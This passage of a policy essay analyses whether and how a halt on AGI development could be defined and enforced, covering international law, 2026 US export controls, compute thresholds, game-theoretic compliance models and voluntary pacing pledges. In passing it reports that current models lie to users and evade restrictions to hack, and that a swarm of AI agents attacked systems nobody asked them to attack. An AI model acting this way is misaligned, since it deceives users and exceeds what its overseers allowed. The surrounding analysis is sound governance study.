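Druzin and colleagues cite three authorities that weigh against their own reading. In 1998, in a dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation", and that precaution could not by itself displace the ordinary reading of a trade agreement. In 2006, a WTO panel ruling on European restrictions on genetically modified products found that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a principle of general or customary international law, and that no international court had settled the matter. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that the principle's reach in general international law was limited to the environment, though within that field he thinks states must act whenever they have reasonable grounds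 for concern about serious harm.

The law-of-the-sea opinions of 2011 and 2024 have since weakened the panel's doubt about the first step of the argument. But those opinions dealt with seabed mining and marine pollution, so they do little to resolve the doubts of Trouwborst and the Appellate Body about the second step. Support for precaution outside the environment rests largely on treaties about particular products and on EU law, which binds only the EU and its members. Extending precaution to AI and human extinction would go much further, and no international court has done so.

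The right to life offers a better route, because the duty to protect life was never limited to the environment. The question is then whether catastrophe from AI is reasonably foreseeable. In June 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI wrote that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* by the UN information centre UNRIC. That makes it harder for governments to say that nobody warned them, although the warning doesn't include a probability.

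### A halt or only regulation, and who could enforce it

Even if every step of the argument holds, the resulting duty is to regulate. Under the human rights rulings, each state can choose how to meet that duty, but it should have laws on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, and remedies for violations of the right to life. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of AI regulation open.

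They come closest to calling for a halt when they argue that governments should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the potential harms, including any threat to human existence. Like the rule that Sachs defends, this one could become a permanent ban if the standard of proof were strict enough. But it would ban only the sale of AGI, so a company could keep training a system that it did not sell. They also concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into precaution in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI mentions moratoriums, but it only requires its parties to assess whether certain uses of AI need one.

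The law is more useful to a government that has already chosen to restrict AI. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected" sources. This is the closest international law comes to the "some scientists" rule. The ruling gives a government a defence when a trading partner complains, but it does not oblige any government to act.

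Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to find an international tribunal with the power to hear a case about precaution and AI. They turn to human rights law partly because its courts and committees already hear complaints. But those bodies have little authority over the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has not accepted the Human Rights Committee's power to hear complaints from individuals. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Neither country is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. A successful case elsewhere could establish that a government had failed to protect life, but that government would still have to write the rules and make companies obey them.

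### What governments can do at home

National governments can act much faster than international courts. On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, which included giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even an Anthropic employee. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government did not publish the order, and that Anthropic attributed the order to concern about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards.

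Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models. It cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it could not check users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The Commerce Department later allowed access for specific trusted partners, then lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on July 1. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the reversal to added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear why officials had changed their minds. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

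A company withdrew two of the world's most advanced models within a day of receiving a single letter from the government. The government needed no new law, and S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to. The government knew which company to write to, and that company was within its jurisdiction and could switch off its customers' access. Governments can therefore stop a known domestic company from offering a known model, at least for a while, so the claim that they cannot stop advanced AI is too broad.

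Stopping research is harder. The letter restricted access by foreigners but did not forbid Anthropic to train new models. It may have hindered the company's foreign staff, but export controls depend on a transfer abroad or to a foreign person. If a team of US citizens developed AGI inside one American building and shared it with nobody else, they would make no transfer that required a license. To stop them, the government would need a different power, such as the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed.

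The letter also gave the United States no authority over a Chinese laboratory working on its own model. The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might misuse American models, so it aimed to deny rivals a technology that American companies would go on developing, which is nearly the opposite of relinquishment. The power might not survive a court challenge either. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export law as unprecedented and reports doubts about whether the government can decide who may use an AI system. Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, so a halt that relied on this power alone would last only as long as the administration wanted.

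The European Union has a much broader statute, the AI Act, in force since August 2024. It sets duties according to risk and bans certain systems and practices, but it does not ban AGI development. Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not directly address human extinction. It provides for a stop button or a similar way for a person to interrupt a high-risk system, but this does not prevent anyone from building another. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

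### The international position in late 2026

In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On November 23, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight.

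Guterres suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. He did not propose a halt, and a secretary-general cannot impose a framework on member states. The first UN dialogue on governing AI, held in Geneva in July, was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. Many countries also want more AI. The Barbados summit called for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These countries may accept limits on the most advanced systems more readily than a ban they think would block their own development.

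Two weeks earlier, on November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron had hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies signed at the launch, and the text remained open to further endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The United States had favoured a lighter approach. In September, executives whom President Donald Trump had brought together signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN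 chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The Paris Call's signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the American letter, which dealt with access to finished models. A government enforcing a halt would need companies to have such mechanisms. But as Stanciuc reports, the declaration sets no shared risk limits, so it doesn't specify a level of danger at which developers would have to stop a training run.

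## What exactly would a halt forbid?

Lawmakers who want to halt AGI must first define it, and critics doubt they can do so precisely enough. In 2001 the sociologist James Hughes objected that no boundary separates safe AI research from dangerous AI research. In 2012 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt found no boundary between narrow AI and AGI either. A program that summarises contracts, one that drafts them and one that runs a law firm differ by degree, and the same improvements in training may lead from each to the next.

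AGI is harder to define in a ban than a weapon is. A treaty can forbid nuclear explosions, or list a nerve agent by its chemical structure, and a chemist can tell whether a sample contains it. AGI is a level of performance, and developers may not know what level a system will reach until they have trained it. A law against AGI therefore needs a proxy that people can observe, preferably before the system exists.

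Some cases are clear even though the boundary is blurred. A spam filter is not AGI, and a system that could replace the whole staff of a university is. But developers would build doubtful cases before they built anything that was clearly AGI, so a halt that took effect only then would come too late.

### Banning an outcome

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition but specifies only the result its signatories want to prevent. It doesn't define superintelligence or include a test for it. People who disagree about details can therefore sign it easily, but a prosecutor could not use it. A company could build superintelligence without realizing it, and sincerely deny doing so until it found out.

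A draft bill that the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) prepared in March quotes an older open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Developers could compare their own models with GPT-4, but they would still have to agree on how to measure power. The draft itself would impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres. A construction site is much easier to recognise than a level of intelligence, but companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

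### Banning traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a ban on an outcome with a list of warning signs. Their summary from early that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. The bill they unveiled three weeks later covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Under that wording, the ban would not cover a system that only equalled people, unless it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which the bill treats as a separate ground for the ban.

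The bill's list of warning signs would probably cover AGI anyway. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. AGI would have that capacity because it could do the full range of human intellectual work, including AI research. The list also includes the capacity to help people design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify a system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

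Reason objects that the list would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors' press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both are listed traits. A defender might answer that a model automates research only if it does the whole job without people. That defense doesn't cover deception, because current models already lie to users, as Scher and colleagues note. So the criticism looks right for general-purpose chatbots. It doesn't apply to all AI, since a program that only reads X-rays has none of the reported traits, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

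In the sponsors' early summary, a new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to repair an offending system. But developers have not fully succeeded in stopping their models from lying. Banning individual traits resembles the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil endorsed, except that some of these traits already occur in the leading general-purpose models.

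### Banning a combination

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, aims to preserve useful AI by forbidding only a combination of properties. He finds "human-level AI" too vague, because it leaves open which humans and which abilities count. He instead describes AGI as a single system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at levels that match or exceed the best people. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous. Developers could keep improving such systems, which Aguirre calls Tool AI, as long as they did not combine all three properties.

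Autonomy is the weak point, because developers can add it after training. They can turn a permitted general model into a forbidden one by wrapping it in software that lets it plan and act for hours without supervision. Aguirre himself noted that major companies were putting vast resources into autonomy.

He uses the definition mainly to assign liability. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would be responsible for any harm, even if they had taken care, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. To prevent AGI, he proposes hard caps on compute, the arithmetic operations used to train or run AI. The cap on training is meant to keep systems from becoming too powerful, and the cap on operation to keep them from working too quickly.

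### Banning large training runs

A compute threshold is a number of operations or chips above which a rule applies. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, would set these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Developers need approval and monitoring for training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and neither for smaller ones.
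- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

People could go on using existing models, but the upper limit is lower than the training compute of some models that anyone can already download. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm.

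The chip limit would make a forbidden training run far too slow outside a monitored facility, unless someone hid a cluster larger than the limit allows. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If a developer gets half of that speed from each of 16 chips, 10^22 operations take about two weeks and 10^24 take about four years.

A compute threshold partly answers Hughes's objection, because nobody has to decide what counts as intelligence. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so they know before they start whether a run is legal. But a threshold can misclassify systems, because the number of operations measures the effort that goes into a system and only indirectly how dangerous it is.

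### How a threshold ages

Training methods and data improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a level that once took C operations takes C / g^t after t years.

US lawmakers have used 10^26 operations to mark out the most advanced systems. Suppose that efficiency triples each year. A result that took 10^26 operations then takes 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, 3.7 × 10^24 after three and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. A little over two months later it takes less than 10^24, and a developer could repeat it legally even under the strict limit in the draft agreement. The outcome depends heavily on the rate of improvement:

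| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10^26 result takes only 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25 |
| 1.9 times | 7 |
| 3 times | 4 |
| 10 times | 2 |

Patel and Han (2026) measured the gain in training efficiency directly, though on a small scale, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one publicly known model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

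The largest of these experiments used 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the draft agreement's upper limit. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or even do harm in small training runs, but help more in larger ones. Progress on the largest models may therefore have been faster than 1.9 times a year. But the same effect means that a threshold becomes outdated more slowly than progress on the most advanced models would suggest. A method that triples efficiency at 10^26 operations may do much less at 10^24, the most a developer who stayed under the limit could use.

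Progress among the most advanced models seems to have sped up in 2026. The evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity, a standard way of expressing the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

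That doesn't mean efficiency is growing seven times as fast, because loss falls both when a company trains with more operations and when it uses them better, and a curve of loss over time doesn't separate the two. A compute threshold would stop companies from adding operations but not from using them better. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), and METR's explanation for the mismatch is still a hypothesis.

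The forum commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it applied two years' worth of research at once in a model from around March. If so, the steep decline probably won't last. Sudden jumps would still make a threshold hard to keep current, because officials could see little change for two years and then find their limit badly out of date.

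### Limiting the result of pretraining

A rule could instead limit what the training achieves. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), describes the idea as a promise by each company not to go below a given loss until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. This is a proposal for voluntary pacing, but a government could use the same measure in a halt. A limit on loss would stay effective longer than a limit on operations, because a company that reached the forbidden loss with very little compute would still have broken the rule.

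A limit on pretraining loss would leave AI developers other ways to improve a model. Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for success at tasks such as writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into that stage, which has safety problems of its own.

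A limit on total training operations would count reinforcement learning but not account for gains in efficiency. Neither limit would cover the compute a finished model uses to work on a problem, which Aguirre's second cap is meant to control.

### Why drafters restrict research too

Scher and colleagues accept that AI could keep improving under a cap on training, so their agreement also restricts research that moves towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. In the table above, a threshold lasts 25 years instead of four if the yearly gain slows from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2.

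Without restrictions on research, officials would have to keep lowering the training limit. If efficiency tripled each year, they would have to cut it from 10^24 operations to about 1.2 × 10^22 within four years to keep permitted models from becoming more capable. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in less than three weeks. Anyone could own that many chips without monitoring, so officials would have to lower the chip limit as well.

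Hughes's objection also applies to restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues intend their restrictions to be narrow, covering certain kinds of machine learning research at first, with possible additions later. But in Patel and Han's experiments, most of the gain came from better data, which they got by collecting more widely from the web and improving how they extracted and filtered the text. Search engines depend on similar work. A ban on new model designs alone would miss the larger source of progress, at least at the small scale Patel and Han tested. A ban on improving data would affect many companies with no interest in AGI. Research restrictions are also relinquishment in Joy's full sense, because they limit the pursuit of knowledge as well as the building of machines.

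### Too wide or too narrow

A halt that forbids too much would stop useful AI, while one that forbids too little would remove little of the risk, because someone could build AGI without breaking the rules. Advocates of a halt have good reason to prefer forbidding too much, since officials can relax a strict rule later but may be unable to undo the creation of AGI.

That preference has a limit, because a wider ban worsens the problem Koonin raises about beneficial applications and makes repeal more likely. Vague wording adds to the problem when penalties are severe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act allows prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason. A cautious company that could not tell whether its model "could lead to" superintelligence might abandon harmless work. It would have less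 to fear from a numerical limit, even a strict one.

Advocates can also reply that laws often rely on imperfect proxies. The legal alcohol limit doesn't perfectly separate safe drivers from dangerous ones, but legislators accept it because the police can test for it, and they change it when they learn more. Scher and colleagues likewise let their thresholds change after the agreement takes effect, and they require consent from only a few governments, starting with the United States and China.

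This reply refutes the claim that nobody can halt AGI without a sharp definition of it, because a halt needs only a measurable limit that developers would reach well before AGI. But the comparison with drink-driving makes a halt look easier than it would be. Alcohol affects drivers much as it did 20 years ago, whereas a given amount of compute produces a more capable system each year. Failures are also more serious, since one undetected drunk driver does limited harm, but a single AGI built under the limit would defeat a halt meant to prevent AGI permanently. A fixed compute threshold is therefore best suited to a halt of a few years. A longer one would depend on restraining research or on two rival governments repeatedly agreeing to tighten the limit.

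## Why would companies or states break a halt, and could penalties deter them?

A clear and measurable limit still fails if the companies and governments it binds do better by breaking it. In his self-interest problem, Koonin assumes that they would, because they would lose money and military power by holding back. Whether he is right depends partly on how dangerous they believe AGI is.

### Two games

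Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed to a halt, and each decides privately whether to stop or carry on. Each cell in the table lists the value of the outcome to A, then its value to B.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A scores 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A scores 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. So A continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

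In these numbers, AGI is a prize. Now suppose both rivals believe that if either continues, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 10 points. This lowers each rival's payoff by an expected 2 points in every cell except the one where both stop.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does best when both stop, but still prefers to continue if B continues. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to stop if it is sure enough that the other will. If B stops with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p − (1 − p) from stopping and 2p from continuing, so A should stop when p is above one half.

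With these invented payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the rivals put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, even if nothing else about them or the technology changes. Good verification might then be enough by itself, because each rival would rather stop if it knew the other had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement needs penalties because proof that B has stopped gives A no reason to stop.

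Both sides have to believe in the danger, though. If A fears a catastrophe and B doesn't, B continues, and A, expecting this, continues too. The reviewer of Barrat's book who argued that extinction is in nobody's interest was in effect describing an assurance game, in which one sceptical government could make cooperation fail.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term "prisoner's dilemma" to American AI companies, none of which can risk slowing down alone. That risk is present in both tables, since a party that stops alone gets the worst score in each. To tell which game the companies are in, we would need to know whether a company would carry on even if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

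Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, a side that cheats gains one point this year, but if the other side responds by continuing too, the cheat loses a point in every later year. The threat of retaliation is weaker with AGI, because whoever builds it first may no longer care what the others do next year.

### The race if a halt fails

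Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. If the AI isn't safe, everyone suffers a disaster.

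A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the leader settles on Δ / e, also up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With any more safety than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. For μ = 2 and e = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

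| Number of teams | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

More competitors increase the danger in both columns, but for different reasons. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each added competitor lowers a team's chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. When everyone knows the capabilities, more competitors tend to narrow the gap between the best two teams, which forces the leader to cut safety.

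Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can make disaster more likely. A team that knows it is almost level with a rival can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while a team without that information can't tell whether the cut would make any difference. Less hostility reduces the risk whether or not teams have this information. When two teams know each other's capabilities, halving hostility (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

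This model assumes that teams cannot stop, make an agreement or punish each other, and that a losing team gains only what the winner's success brings everyone. It therefore describes what happens when a halt collapses or never starts. Its result about information is a poor argument against inspections, which would show a government whether its rival was racing at all. But if inspections revealed a close race and the agreement was too weak to stop it, they could make the race more dangerous.

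### When cheating pays

Penalties can keep a halt together even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let d be the chance that overseers detect a violation, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating. A party that cares only about its expected gain will comply if

d × F ≥ G.

If the gain from breaking a halt (G) is 100 and the penalty (F) is 400, the chance of detection (d) must be at least 25% to deter a violation. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must rise to 1,000. Secrecy and the limits of inspection lower d, so they raise the penalty needed.

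The condition assumes that every detected violator is punished. If overseers punish only half of the violators they catch, a penalty of 400 averages 200 per violator caught, and the chance of detection has to double to 50% to deter violations equally well.

A country that has already built AGI may be able to resist punishment, so only the prospect of being detected before that point can deter it. Slow projects are therefore easier to deter, because there is more time to discover them. If a secret project takes five years and has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance of discovery before it finishes is about 41%, and a penalty of 244 is enough.

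If overseers also shut down any project they discover, the cheat collects G only when they miss the project. The condition becomes d × F ≥ (1 − d) × G. With a penalty of 400, the chance of detection has to reach 20% instead of 25%. At a 10% chance of detection, the required penalty falls only from 1,000 to 900, so shutting projects down adds little deterrence when overseers seldom find them.

Fear of the technology lowers G. In the assurance game, A loses a point by continuing when B has stopped, so G is negative and no penalty is needed to deter A. But a government that expects a rival to build AGI and use it to dominate the world may value building it first as highly as its own survival, and no penalty could outweigh that.

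### Fines, prison and sanctions

Fines are a weak deterrent when the gain from cheating is very large. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Suppose that cheating would add a tenth of that, $200 billion, to a company's value, and that regulators had a 10% chance of catching it. To deter cheating, the fine would have to be $2 trillion, the value of the whole company. No fine can take more than a company has, so a government that relied on fines would need a much better chance of detection.

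Prison is a stronger threat because it falls on individuals. An engineer or manager who helps a company cheat gets only a small share of the profit, so G is small, but could face the full sentence, so F is very large. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that sentence would be up to 20 years in some cases. The threat works only where the government wants to prosecute, so it would do little to deter staff on a government's own secret project.

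The usual penalties against states are economic. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them as well as the target, and they take time to work, so a government close to AGI might wait them out. Cutting off AI chips is more direct because it slows the forbidden project itself, but it has less effect on a country that has stockpiled chips or can make its own. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips to China, so it has less left to threaten. It could offer to relax those restrictions in return for compliance, but the extra chips would make it easier for China to cheat.

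The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes much harsher measures. Members could act against any state, whether or not it had joined, on credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. They would normally begin with steps such as trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, they could seize chips, sabotage the project through cyberattacks or destroy its hardware by force.

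These threats are believable against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, both of which must consent before the agreement can start. Both have nuclear weapons, and the threats would deter them only if each believed the other would risk a war over a data centre.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will make such threats without any treaty. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. They could corrupt a training run with a covert cyberattack or, if that failed, bomb the data centres. The prospect of sabotage should deter each state from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations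 between the great powers.

In the compliance condition, sabotage mainly reduces G, because a project that rivals are likely to wreck is worth less. It also needs no court or United Nations vote. But it doesn't amount to a halt, because each state could keep developing AI up to the point its rivals would tolerate, and those rivals might never say where that point was.

The danger is that a state whose data centres have been bombed will retaliate and the conflict will escalate. That state may not believe the attack was meant only to slow its AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build large data centres far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people. Those steps would reduce the damage from a justified strike but would do less about mistaken ones.

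A government that used sabotage to enforce a halt could often hit the wrong target. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies would detect such a project 80% of the time but raise a false alarm 5% of the time when no such project existed. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%, so about three alarms in four would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack projects that complied with the halt. Waiting for certainty would reduce these mistakes, but the government might then act too late. Sabotage is therefore more useful as a threat against large, visible projects than as a way to stop hidden ones.

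### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

No government has imposed a halt, so the best evidence about behaviour comes from requests and promises to slow down voluntarily. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI the same year.

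In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. If he is right, the laboratories lost little by ignoring the letter, though competition would have discouraged them from pausing anyway.

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Stopping alone earns the lowest score in both games, so a promise to do so is harder to keep whenever rivals continue.

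By the summer, Anthropic wanted leading laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement says every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

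The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the leading laboratories to work together and said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### What the companies' leaders said

In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. In his September 12 essay, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

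He promised less than he recommended. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Limits on the rate of progress would come later, through coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

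Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of rival companies responded within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. None of these statements set a limit on speed or a date for slowing down. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their appeal would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

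Trump was unsympathetic, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 29, he and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

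The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and does not limit the pace of development. Basu reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start". The audits might raise d, the chance of detecting bad practice, but F, the penalty, is close to zero because a company that broke its commitments would face little beyond embarrassment.

### The antitrust suit

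Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, had agreed to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs based their case on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

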